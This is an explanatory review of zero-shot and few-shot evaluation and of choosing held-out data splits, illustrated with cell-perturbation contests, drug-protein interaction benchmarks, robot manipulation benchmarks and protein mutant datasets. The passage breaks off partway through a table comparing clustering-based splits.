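# Testing Whether Learned Predictors Generalise to Unseen Variants: Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Evaluation

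## What zero-shot and few-shot evaluation mean

Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation test whether a trained predictor works on a kind of case that its training data did not include. In a zero-shot test, the model receives no labelled examples of the new kind (a label is the correct answer attached to an example). In a few-shot test, it first receives a small, stated number of them. Researchers run these tests on models of cells and proteins, forecasting systems, image and text classifiers, and language models, generally because people want predictions for cases that they could measure only a little or not at all.

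In *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), for example, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, announced a contest to predict what happens inside human cells when an experimenter turns down the activity of one gene, which is called a knockdown. The contest covered six cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing from one original sample. For each line, teams received readings of gene activity in untreated cells and a list of genes to knock down. They could train on any data from other lines, but Arc withheld every response it had measured in these six.

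### A new example or a new variant

Here, each cell line is a variant, meaning a distinct version of the subject of prediction. Each variant has many examples, and each example is one knockdown together with the cells' response to it.

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as which version to keep, and leave the test set alone until the final score. The validation and test sets need to be separate because picking the best of many versions on one set makes its score on that set look too good. Arc applied the same idea to whole cell lines, using three for a live leaderboard and three for the final ranking. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reported in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) that the two sets of scores agreed fairly well across 638 teams, but that the order shifted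 noticeably among the leaderboard's top 20.

The split is the rule that assigns data to the three parts, and it is usually random. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of over 400 papers on language processing, note that for decades researchers commonly required only that training and test data be different, and ensured this by dividing the data at random. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 knockdowns in each of four cell lines and sets aside a random fifth for testing. The training set then holds about 800 knockdowns from every line, so each test item is a new example from a line whose responses the model has already seen hundreds of times. If the laboratory instead holds out one entire line, the model trains on 3,000 knockdowns from the other three and must predict responses in a line where it has seen no knockdowns.

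Hupkes and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. Write x for the input, y for the correct output, and split their joint distribution into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Under a random split, the distribution of inputs and the relation between inputs and outputs are the same in training and test. With a new variant, the inputs may change (covariate shift), the correct output for a given input may change (label shift), or both may change (full shift). A new cell line plausibly changes both, since its untreated cells look different and the same knockdown can have a different effect in them. Including the untreated readings in the input can reduce the problem if the response depends on the cell's starting state through a rule that holds in every line, because then only the inputs are new. Such a rule may not exist, however, and the readings may not capture enough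 of the starting state.

Predicting for a held-out variant is a different problem from predicting for a new example, but not always a harder one. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tested a model, ADAPERT, both on new gene knockdowns in familiar cell lines and on the leukaemia line K562, which was missing from training. On K562, a simple averaging baseline had the highest correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity. Most effects carried over from the other lines, and the baseline alone reached a correlation of 0.7 or more for 59% of the test knockdowns. ADAPERT was designed to predict the effects of new knockdowns, which did not guarantee it an advantage on a new cell line.

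Test data for a new variant also tend to differ from the training data in other ways. In *OCCAM* (2026), five deep learning models predicted gene activity in H1, a line of embryonic stem cells held out of their training. The models' average errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.20, while predicting the average untreated cell gave an error of 0.014. But the H1 data also came from a different laboratory assay, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new cells from that of the new assay.

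### Notation

| Term or symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Source variants | The variants available for training |
| Target variants | The variants kept out of training to test transfer |
| Budget, k | The number of labelled target examples allowed, counting any used for tuning or for choosing between models |
| Support set | The k target examples given to the model |
| Query set | Separate target examples on which the model is scored |
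| s(k) | The score on the query set after the model has used k examples |
| G(k) = s(k) − s(0) | The gain from those examples |

Zero-shot evaluation measures s(0), the model's score when no labelled examples of the target variant have been used for training, prompting or tuning. Any use of the support set to change the predictions is adaptation. If a model scores 0.40 before adaptation and 0.46 after adaptation on ten examples, the gain G(10) is 0.06. Both scores must come from the same query set, or the gain will include any difference in difficulty between the two sets. If the score measures error, an improvement makes the gain negative.

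A learning curve plots s(k) against k, starting at k = 0. The crossover budget is the smallest budget at which one method's curve passes another's or a zero-shot score.

The unit of k also needs to be stated. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a dataset with about 1,000 cells for each knockdown, so ten knockdowns could count as ten examples or about 10,000. The knockdown is the more natural unit here because each one requires a separate intervention, and a thousand cells with the same gene turned down provide little information about the other genes.

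### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot learning" began as a play on "one-shot learning", an older name in computer vision for learning a category from a single example. Two papers in 2008 had already described the problem as "dataless classification" and "zero-data learning". *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name that lasted. Its goal was a classifier that could use knowledge of each class's properties to predict classes missing from its training set. Computer vision researchers then adopted the idea. For example, a model that has learned to recognise horses, but has never been given a picture of a zebra, may still identify one if it also has the information that zebras look like striped horses.

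*A Simple Exponential Family Framework for Zero-Shot Learning* (Verma and Rai, 2017) presents a simple way to recognise classes without training images from descriptions of their attributes. Each class c has a list of numbers, a_c, that describes its attributes. For every class with training images, the method estimates the average μ_c and spread of the image features. It then fits a regression that predicts these averages from the attributes. In the linear version, μ_c ≈ W·a_c, where W is a table of weights. For a class without training images, the method multiplies the same W by the new class's attributes to estimate its average, and estimates the spread similarly. It assigns a test image to the class under which the image's features are most probable. The untreated-cell readings in Arc's contest serve much the same purpose as the attribute list.

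"Zero-shot" often means that a model pretrained on broad data is used without further training for a particular task. *Cell-JEPA* (2026) uses the word this way, testing how well the pretrained model's numerical summaries of blood cells separated known cell types. An evaluation can be zero-shot in this sense even if the pretraining data included similar cells.

**Prompting a language model without worked examples** means describing the task in ordinary words and giving no solved cases. Hupkes and colleagues explain that the description matters because the same sentence may be correctly labelled "negative" when the task is to judge its sentiment and "positive" when the task is to detect toxic language. The description lets the model distinguish the two tasks and switch between them without further training. This is the most recent of the three usages, judging by the earliest work they cite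 for it, which dates from 2020.

The same experiment can count as zero-shot under one definition but not another. Suppose a team in Arc's 2026 contest trains a model on published K562 knockdowns and then predicts responses in Arc's test lines. Arc calls this zero-shot because the training data include no responses from the test lines. *CisTransCell* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a gene, or combination of genes, that is not perturbed in the training data. According to DeepTech深科技, 277 of the 300 test genes already appear in public K562 data, so at most 23 of the 300 predictions in each line would qualify. Under the *Cell-JEPA* definition, the entry is not zero-shot because the team trained its model to predict the effects of knockdowns.

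None of these usages is a mistake, but readers cannot learn from the label alone what was new. *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (2026) reports two scores for this reason. Its model, RELAY, was trained on three cell lines and had only untreated cells from a fourth, RPE1. It had to classify genes as rising, falling or unchanged after a knockdown. Of 37,942 test questions, 1,511 paired a knockdown with a gene whose response was already in the training labels for another line. RELAY scored 0.76 on the whole set (1 is perfect) and 0.72 with those questions removed. It beat a simple baseline both times.

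Unlabelled data from the target variant cause further confusion about what counts as zero-shot. *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (2025) points out that a Genentech model tested on "unseen cell lines (zero-shot)" had been trained on data from those lines in their untreated state. The test still satisfies k = 0, which concerns only labels, but the model had more data than it would have for a line that appeared after training. Verma and Rai call the setting transductive if the unlabelled data are the test items themselves, and semi-supervised if they are other items from the new classes.

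### Two ways to use a few examples

"Few-shot" is similarly ambiguous. In language-model work it often means in-context learning, where the user places a few solved cases in the prompt before the question. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, so the model returns to s(0) if the user deletes the examples. It can also mean fine-tuning, where the developer uses the examples to change the weights, and the change persists.

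In Hupkes and colleagues' notation, pretraining produces weights θ̂, and a later training stage uses labelled data to turn θ̂ into θ*. For in-context learning, the labelled dataset in that later stage is empty, so the model answers using its pretrained weights, with the solved cases included in its input. Arc applies in-context learning outside language in Stack, a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions.

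Arc's first contest, in 2025, is an example of the other route. Arc released some labelled responses from H1 cells and asked entrants to predict responses to further knockdowns in the same line. A prize-winning team from Altos Labs pretrained a model on about 7 million cells, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set aimed at H1. But the pretraining data already included the contest's H1 training data, so the model before fine-tuning cannot give a true s(0) for that line.

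Adaptation can also be very slight. TransPert, another prize-winner in 2025, combined published results from other cell lines and used the H1 training data to choose how far to scale its predictions up or down. This involves a handful of numbers at most, but the labelled target examples used to choose them still count towards k.

In Verma and Rai's method one can watch the new examples take over. The zero-shot estimate μ̂ for a class serves as a starting guess, and N labelled examples x₁, …, x_N update it:

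μ_new = (μ̂ + x₁ + … + x_N) / (1 + N)

The guess made from the description has the same weight as one real image, so it makes up half of the new average when there is one real image and a tenth when there are nine. In the paper, N is the number of examples per class, so five images for each of ten new classes make a budget of k = 50.

### Why run both tests

A zero-shot score measures what the model already carries over to the new variant. It is the only score that matters when no support set can be collected. Arc moved to a zero-shot contest in 2026 partly because many cells of medical interest, such as rare types and diseased cells that do not survive faithfully in culture, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

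In Arc's analysis of the 2026 results, as reported by DeepTech深科技, the ten leading models on the leaderboard cell lines predicted responses to the same knockdown that were too similar across lines, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 against a measured 0.55. This suggests that the shared part of the response carried over, but much of what is specific to each line did not. That may already be changing. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict departures from the average response. Over 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average itself.

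A few-shot score measures how easily someone can correct the model with a little data from the new variant. In 2025 the Arc Institute thought few-shot evaluation was the more sensible place to begin. Its launch announcement (2025) says that it released H1 training data because generalising to a new cell context is hard. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025* adds that most published datasets cover only a handful of cell lines, which made a true zero-shot test "likely premature".

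Which method works best can depend on how many examples are available. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) held out each of four cell lines in turn, set aside a fifth of its knockdowns as the query set, and varied how many of the others the models were given. With 10 observed knockdowns, a few-shot version of its BiPert model did best. With 25 to 50, it was level with a rival, COMPASS-X, and with 100, the ordinary version of BiPert outperformed both. This suggests that a laboratory that can run only ten experiments should choose a different model from one that can run a hundred.

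## Choosing what the model must not have seen

What to hold out depends on how people will use the predictor. Before splitting the data, it helps to describe one future prediction in a sentence and note what will be new in it. For instance, a hospital laboratory might want to predict how a new patient's cells will respond to gene knockdowns already measured in other people's cells. Only the patient is new, so the test should hold out all data from some patients and keep the same knockdowns in training. A drug company that wants to screen new compounds against a protein it has studied for years should instead hold out compounds and keep the protein in training.

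Holding out too little makes the score too optimistic. But if the hospital holds out too much, by testing its model on new patients and new knockdowns together, it may reject a model that would have worked well for the predictions the hospital needs.

### Kinds of novelty

| Kind of novelty | Example with cells |
|---|---|
| New example of a known variant | One more knockdown in a cell line with hundreds of knockdowns in training |
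| New combination of known parts | Two genes turned down together, after training on each one alone |
| New variant | A cell line with no knockdowns in training |
| New family | All cell lines derived from blood, after training only on other tissues |
| New context | A familiar cell line measured with a different laboratory assay |

The table does not list these in order of difficulty, and one test can involve several of them. The H1 test in *OCCAM*, for example, combined a new cell line with a new assay.

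Holding out a whole family is a stricter test than holding out a single variant. Variants often have close relatives, such as language models derived from the same base model. If one of them is in the training set, predicting another may require little transfer.

Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested several degrees of novelty. They trained a model to imitate programs that search for good machine-learning settings, such as how fast a network should learn. Each task has a search space, which is the list of settings and their allowed ranges. The researchers held out 60 tasks whose search spaces appeared in training and 249 tasks from seven search spaces that did not. They also tested the model on a benchmark family that was absent from training.

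On new tasks in known search spaces, the model's results were often close to those of the original programs. The tests on unseen search spaces differed in difficulty. The match was still close on TabRepo, a collection of results on tabular data, but weaker on synthetic mathematical functions, which varied much more. On the new family, the model followed the original programs less closely than in most other tests, but its final results were comparable.

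### Two-factor data

Many predictors take a pair as input, such as a drug and a protein, a knockdown and a cell line, or a language model and a task. One can picture the data as a grid, with one factor in the rows and the other in the columns. In this example, the designer has held out all of drug 4 and protein D, along with three scattered pairs:

| | Protein A | Protein B | Protein C | Protein D |
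|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | train | train | new pair | new protein |
| Drug 2 | train | new pair | train | new protein |
| Drug 3 | new pair | train | train | new protein |
| Drug 4 | new drug | new drug | new drug | both new |

A random split usually produces "new pair" cells, where training includes the drug and the protein but not the two together. The other three kinds of cell test transfer, and each needs its own score. Few cells are new on both sides. Holding out a fifth of the drugs and a fifth of the proteins from a full grid makes only 4% of the pairs new on both sides and 32% new on one side, leaving 64% for training.

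*SP-DTI* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared models that predict whether a drug interacts with a protein. Its main dataset, BIOSNAP, has 4,510 drugs, 2,181 proteins and 13,741 known interactions. BIOSNAP records only positive cases, so the researchers drew an equal number of negatives from pairs with no recorded interaction. Some of those pairs may have real interactions that nobody has tested.

The first test divided the drug-protein pairs at random. The second measured performance on new drugs by moving every pair involving a chosen 20% of the drugs to the test set, and the third did the same for proteins. For the fourth, similar drugs and similar proteins were grouped into clusters. Models were trained on pairs from 60% of the drug clusters and 60% of the protein clusters, then tested on pairs involving the remaining clusters. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random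 true interaction above a random negative pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Random split | New drugs | New proteins | New clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA | 0.876 | 0.849 | 0.767 | – |
| DeepConv-DTI | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.766 | – |
| MolTrans | 0.895 | 0.853 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| DrugBAN | 0.903 | 0.872 | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| 3DProt-DTA | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.663 |
| SP-DTI | 0.931 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.773 |

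The five older models lost about 0.03 to 0.04 on new drugs, but 0.11 to 0.13 on new proteins. Testing one of them only on new drugs would therefore give a poor idea of how it performs on new proteins. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to proteins being far larger and more complicated than drugs, and to the dataset containing relatively few proteins.

The random split also hid most of the difference between the models. SP-DTI, the researchers' own model, led the next best by 0.028 there and by 0.091 on new proteins. They attribute the lead to features from ESM-2, a model pretrained on about 65 million protein sequences. That is plausible, but they tested removing the pretrained features only on the random split, where the score fell from 0.931 to 0.913. It is still unclear how much the features help with new proteins.

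Neither of the two harder tests isolates a single cause. BIOSNAP has only about six labelled pairs per drug, counting negatives, so some drugs in the new-protein test may have had no pairs left in training. The cluster test also leaves less training data, because 60% of the clusters on each side would cover only 36% of the grid if all clusters were the same size. This may explain part of the drop in the last column. MolTrans and DrugBAN scored below 0.7 in that column even though their training included unlabelled data from the new clusters.

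### Predicting how language models will score

The same grid applies to predicting how well a language model will do on a test that nobody has yet run on it. The rows are models and the columns are tasks, each with many individual questions, or items. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. They distinguish two kinds of prediction:

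- **Interpolation** estimates a model's score on new items from tasks where the predictor may use some of that model's answers.
- **Extrapolation** estimates its score on tasks where the predictor has none of that model's answers.

With 16 answers from a test model, the paper's best method predicted the model's accuracy on 112 extrapolation tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and with 128 answers, below 6. If the model is the variant, these answers are its labelled examples, so the budget is k = 16 or k = 128.

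However, the extrapolation tasks were new only in a limited sense. The 55 models used for training had answered every item in them, so the researchers could estimate each item's difficulty in advance. A benchmark that no model has answered would be a harder test. Krumdick and colleagues also chose the ten test models at random from 65 models that came from 26 organisations, so many test models were probably closely related to a model used for training.

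Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *MODELLENS*, tested new tasks and new models separately. ModelLens recommends models for a dataset after training on 1.62 million published results. It can rank a model that has no results yet because it uses information such as the model's size, family and description. The researchers compared the predicted and true rankings using a weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to the top places. Its value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

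| Test | ModelLens | ZAP, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results for known models and datasets | 0.868 | 0.763 |
| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 |
| 375 new models | 0.402 | 0.307 |

ModelLens did much better on new datasets than on new models, while ZAP did slightly better on new models. A designer therefore can't tell from the data alone which of the two is harder, because that also depends on the method.

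The 375 new models could still belong to families that were in training. Cai and colleagues therefore also removed 13 entire families from training, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, and compared the result with a version of ModelLens trained on all the families. The quality of the top ten recommendations, measured from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.761 to 0.723. But τ fell from 0.157 to −0.075, so the full ranking was no better than chance.

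The researchers argue that a good shortlist matters more to users than the exact order. That is reasonable, but a shortlist score of 0.72 is not hard to reach. In their test on missing results, ranking models by size alone scored 0.716 on the same measure, with a τ of −0.02. Holding out a family also lowered performance by very different amounts, from essentially zero for the Yi models to 0.168 for DeepSeek. A test with only one held-out family could therefore have suggested either that holding out a family matters or that it doesn't.

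This experiment also covered the "both new" case in the grid, since some of the test datasets were missing from training too. For the top ten, removing the families caused a loss of 0.034 on known datasets and 0.045 on new ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that a predictor's performance on a new family doesn't depend much on whether it has seen the dataset. Their results for the full ranking support this less well, since τ fell by 0.20 on known datasets and 0.29 on new ones.

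### Levels in robot benchmarks

Robotics researchers often arrange kinds of novelty into levels. Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *VIMA*, introduced VIMA-Bench, a set of 17 simulated tabletop tasks with four levels of test:

1. **Placement:** the instructions and objects are familiar, but the objects are in new positions.
2. **Combination:** known shapes and textures appear in new pairings. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a model whose training included red objects and squares, but never a red square.
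3. **New objects:** the shapes and textures themselves are new.
4. **New tasks:** the robot receives types of instruction that were not in training. Jiang and colleagues reserved four of the 17 tasks for this.

Jiang and colleagues describe each level as strictly harder than the one before because it departs further from the training data. However, *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists nearly identical average success rates for the original VIMA model at successive levels, 81.6% and 81.5%. The study left out level 4 because it does not apply to many of the tasks, so the results cover new arrangements and objects but not new tasks.

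*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), another simulated benchmark, can hold out an entire environment. It has four versions of a desk, A to D, with different textures and with the drawer, sliding door, button and switch in different positions. A robot arm must follow instructions such as "open the drawer", often in chains of five. Researchers can train and test on D (D→D), train on all four desks and test on D (ABCD→D), or train on A, B and C and test on D (ABC→D). Only ABC→D tests transfer to a new desk, but its label is easy to confuse with ABCD→D. *RoboSeed* (2026) notes that its own result is for ABCD→D and therefore does not test this transfer.

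Mees and colleagues tested a baseline robot with one fixed camera in all three settings:

| Training → test | Single tasks completed | First instruction of a chain completed | First two completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → D | 53.9% | 48.9% | 12.9% |
| A, B, C, D → D | 35.6% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| A, B, C → D | 38.6% | 20.2% | 0.2% |

On single tasks, the robot did slightly better when D was missing from training, but with ten trials for each of 34 tasks, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. With a camera added to the gripper, including D in training raised the score from 38.0% to 49.7%. The drop in performance on a new desk is clearer in the chains, partly because each one requires several successes in a row.

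Robots have improved greatly on this test. The fixed-camera baseline completed none of its five-instruction chains in the ABC→D setting, while *IGRD* (2026) reports completing 62.3% with the same kind of camera. A new desk can still be much harder than a familiar one. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that its robot completed an average of 2.52 instructions per chain when it trained and tested in the same environment, and 1.30 in an unseen one.

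The novelty of Desk D is also fairly mild. Mees and colleagues note that every element of the scene appeared in the training environments, in other locations. Desk D is therefore closer to a new combination of known parts than to a new kind of room, and success on it is weak evidence that a robot could work in a real kitchen.

When a robot fails at desk D, it is hard to tell why, because the textures and the layout changed together. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, propose making one change at a time to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". They classify each change by what it affects:

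- **Visual** changes alter what the camera shows at the start, such as the lighting.
- **Semantic** changes alter the instruction, for example to "put the orange object on the plate".
- **Behavioural** changes alter the movements that the robot needs to make, as a heavier carrot might.

A change can belong to more than one of these groups. A new object may look different, have a different name and require a different grip. In over 1,600 trials on real robots, Gao and colleagues found that openly available models often performed poorly under semantic changes, despite pretraining on internet-scale language data. A single score for a new room could not have shown that. But a real new room changes many things at once, so single changes are better for finding the cause of a failure than for estimating how often the robot will fail in use.

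### When the choice reverses the result

The choice of what to hold out can also change which method performs best. ExPert is a neural network that uses a cell's gene activity to identify which gene an experimenter turned down. The ExPert benchmark has 34 held-out sets of cells, called views. Some views contain a new cell line. Others contain T cells, a type of immune cell, from a new donor or from a known donor under a new experimental condition.

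*How Far Can Linear Go?* compared ExPert with BiPert-ID, a much simpler linear method, on the same test cells. BiPert-ID averages the effect of each knockdown over the training data, then finds the closest match to the new cells. The table gives the share of knockdowns for which each method ranked the correct gene in the top ten of 1,157 candidates.

| What was new | Views | ExPert | BiPert-ID |
|---|---|---|---|
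| Condition, with a known donor | 12 | 0.752 | 0.442 |
| Donor | 12 | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Cell line | 10 | 0.426 | 0.539 |
| All views | 34 | 0.482 | 0.449 |

ExPert, the neural network, has the better overall average, but its lead comes entirely from donors whose cells were already in training under another condition. BiPert-ID did better on every new donor and on nine of the ten new cell lines. This is probably because ExPert learned features of particular donors, which helped when the same donor appeared again but not with others. BiPert-ID's developers made the comparison, but they used ExPert's own benchmark, so they are less likely to have picked a test to suit their method.

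The overall winner also depends on how many views of each kind the benchmark contains. If it had eight new-condition views instead of twelve, with the same average scores, BiPert-ID would lead 0.450 to 0.446. Neither overall average would help someone choose a method. A laboratory that wants to study new conditions in donors it has already measured should prefer ExPert, while a hospital that expects new patients should prefer BiPert-ID.

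## Building the split

After choosing what should be new, a designer needs a fixed procedure for placing every example in training, validation or test. Exact duplicates should be removed first, because copies of one example could otherwise end up on opposite sides of the split. *Monkey King Bang* (2026), which presents a model for many kinds of scientific data, first deletes exact duplicates, assigns each cluster of similar proteins and each group of molecules with the same core structure entirely to one side, and then checks the finished split for overlap.

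| Procedure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the examples | Close relatives of test examples stay in training |
| Leave one group out | A group label for each example | Different groups may still be closely related |
| Similarity clustering | A similarity measure and a threshold | The measure may miss the resemblance that matters |
| Embedding-guided | A model that turns each example into a list of numbers | The split depends on that model |
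| By date | Reliable dates | Later data may repeat earlier data |
| By combination | Two labelled factors | Each part is familiar on its own |

### Random splits and splits by position

A protein with 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single mutants, because each amino acid can be replaced with any of the other 19 standard ones. A laboratory might measure how well each mutant works and want to know whether a model can predict the results.

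In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts, called folds. They train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. Here, each test fold has 380 mutants and the other 1,520 are for training. Under a random split, a test mutant shares its position with 18 other mutants, each of which has a chance of about 80% of being in training. The expected number in training is therefore:

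18 × 1,520 / 1,899 ≈ 14.4

If the researchers assign mutants to folds at random, the chance that none of the 18 other mutants at a test mutant's position is in training is less than one in a trillion. If they assign whole positions instead, each fold holds all 19 mutants at each of 20 positions. The training set still has 1,520 mutants, but none shares a position with a test mutant.

A linear model on one-hot features shows why this matters. These features record only which amino acid stands at each position, using 20 numbers per position, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose the model has to predict the effect of putting tryptophan at position 37, and no training mutant has tryptophan there. Under a random split, the training set still contains about 14 other mutants in which position 37 lost its original amino acid, and the model predicts something close to their average. If the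 training set has no mutants at position 37, the model has nothing to average and gives the same prediction for every mutant in the test fold.

Notin, Kollasch and colleagues (2023), in *ProteinGym*, assembled a benchmark that includes 217 experiments of this kind, with 2.4 million mutants in total. It has a zero-shot setting and a supervised setting, in which models train on labels from the tested protein. Groth, Kerrn and colleagues (2024), in *Kermut*, describe the three ways of making folds in the supervised setting:

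- **Random:** each mutant goes to a random fold.
- **Modulo:** every fifth position goes to the same fold. In the example, one fold would hold positions 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 96.
- **Contiguous:** each fold is one of five equal segments of the protein, such as positions 1 to 20.

Modulo and contiguous folds both keep all mutants at a position in the same fold, but modulo folds leave the neighbouring positions in training. If position 51 is in the test fold, positions 50 and 52 are in training, with 19 mutants each. Under the contiguous split, position 51 is in the segment from 41 to 60, so the nearest training position is 61. Only the 8 positions next to the four cuts, out of 100, have an adjacent position in training when they are tested.

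Neighbouring positions are informative because they lie close together in the folded protein, often in similar surroundings. But the chain folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the chain can also touch, and the contiguous split can still put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Groth and colleagues' model, Kermut, bases its predictions partly on the physical distance between mutated positions. When they removed that component, its score fell by about 0.05 on both the modulo and contiguous splits, but by only 0.004 on the random split. This suggests that Kermut still benefits from physically close training positions under the contiguous split.

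The table gives average Spearman correlations on ProteinGym, where 1 means a method ranks the mutants perfectly and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true one. The first four rows come from Groth and colleagues. The last comes from *Can Tabular In-Context Learners Generalize to Biomolecular Property Prediction?* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested TabPFN3, a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. An embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained model computes for an input.

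| Method | Random | Modulo | Contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot features | 0.579 | 0.027 | 0.064 |
| One-hot features plus a zero-shot score (TranceptEVE) | 0.550 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| Embeddings from ESM-1v | 0.639 | 0.506 | 0.481 |
| Kermut | 0.744 | 0.633 | 0.610 |
| TabPFN3 with ESM-C embeddings and other features | 0.782 | 0.633 | 0.570 |

One-hot features come within 0.06 of the ESM-1v embeddings on the random split, but fall almost to zero when the training and test sets share no positions. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, found that pretraining helped even less on random splits. They fitted the same simple regression to one-hot features and to embeddings from 14 protein language models. One-hot features did better until the regression was trained on a large share of the data, but their scores also dropped to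 near zero when positions were separate. From the random splits alone, a reader could have concluded that the pretrained models were hardly worth using.

The split also affects which additions to a model look useful. Adding a zero-shot score to one-hot features slightly lowered the result on the random split but raised it by almost 0.4 on the contiguous split. With the much richer features that Guan and colleagues used, adding zero-shot scores raised the result slightly on the random and modulo splits but lowered it by 0.024 on the contiguous split.

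TabPFN3's lead over Kermut on the random split disappears on the other two. The two papers average the experiments somewhat differently, so small gaps between the last two rows mean little. But Kermut also leads overall, by 0.657 to 0.642, when Guan and colleagues apply ProteinGym's averaging to both.

A random split imitates the problem well when a laboratory has measured a scattered 80% of all mutants and wants to predict the rest. A contiguous split is closer when the laboratory has studied one region of the protein and wants predictions for another. *NABench* (2025) offers both splits for DNA and RNA sequences. Mutants with several changes are hard to assign in position-based splits, since a double mutant may have one change at a training position and the other at a test position. Spinner and colleagues left such mutants out.

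ProteinGym's three supervised splits all train and test on mutants of the same protein, so none of them tests generalisation to a new protein. If each protein counts as a variant, all three splits test new examples of a known variant.

### Leaving out one group at a time

To test whether a predictor transfers to a new protein, researchers have to hold out every example of that protein from training. In a leave-one-group-out split, they label each example with its group, train on all groups but one, test on the group they left out, and repeat this for every group. When there are many groups, they usually save time by dividing whole groups among five folds.

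*Beyond Random Splits* (Cheng, Wu and Ming, 2026) used this method to test predictions of drug resistance. A mutation can make a drug bind less strongly to its target protein, and the models had to predict the change in binding. The data contained 3,125 examples from 166 proteins. One of the five models used plain lists of features, and the other four used a graph of the protein's structure. The average correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 under a random split, and from 0.04 to 0.15 when no protein appeared in both the training and test sets.

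Over 95% of the random split's test examples came from proteins that were also in training, so it hardly tested the models on new proteins. The feature-list model was practically tied for best on the random split, with a correlation of 0.55, but came last on new proteins, with 0.04. The best correlation on new proteins was 0.15, but it varied so much between folds that the lead could easily be due to chance. All five models therefore transferred poorly, and the experiment does not establish which transferred best.

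Groups with different labels can contain close relatives, since two proteins may have different names in a database but nearly the same sequence. Groups can also differ greatly in size. In the ChEMBL database of drug experiments, more than a third of the proteins appear in only one experiment of a given type, while the most popular appears in over 900. A test set drawn at random from these experiments would mostly measure performance on popular proteins.

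Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications*, dealt with both problems by clustering similar proteins and taking at most one test experiment from each cluster. For screening compounds against a new protein, they kept every protein in the test clusters out of training. For improving a known series of compounds, they held out only the test experiment, because chemists at that stage often have earlier data on the same protein. In both cases, they removed from training any compound-protein pair that also appeared in the test.

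### Clustering by similarity

If the data have no suitable group labels, or the groups overlap, researchers can create groups from the examples themselves:

1. Measure the similarity between examples.
2. Link every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.
3. Treat all examples that are connected by links as one cluster.
4. Assign whole clusters to training, validation or test, keeping the sizes and labels balanced.
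5. For each test example, check how similar its closest training example is.

*SaltyMeta* (2026) predicts whether a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) tastes salty. It grouped peptides with a similarity of 0.80 or more before splitting its small dataset into 456 peptides for training and 124 for testing.

Larger datasets need faster tools such as *SpanSeq* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues, 2024), which compares sequences by the short stretches they share. This is much faster than aligning them letter by letter and works even for whole genomes. SpanSeq then distributes the clusters of similar sequences across the required number of sets, and swaps clusters between sets for as long as this makes the sets more even. It can balance the labels as well as the sizes.

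Older tools such as CD-HIT and MMseqs2 are less suitable. They were built mainly to remove redundant sequences from large databases, and may compare a new sequence with only one representative of each cluster. Two very similar sequences can therefore end up in different clusters, and then on different sides of the split.

Linking all similar pairs avoids this, but if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. In a dense dataset, such chains can connect nearly everything, leaving no way to divide it. The tool in *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) can cut a large cluster at its sparsest connections, then delete any training example still linked to a test example. It finds the links without comparing every pair, but misses a few.

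Lavertu and colleagues tested Refnd on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides. The models had to predict how much of each peptide is needed to stop *E. coli* from growing. The researchers set the threshold at 50% sequence identity for both MMseqs2 and Refnd. The table gives the average correlation over ten splits.

| Model | Random split | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
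| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

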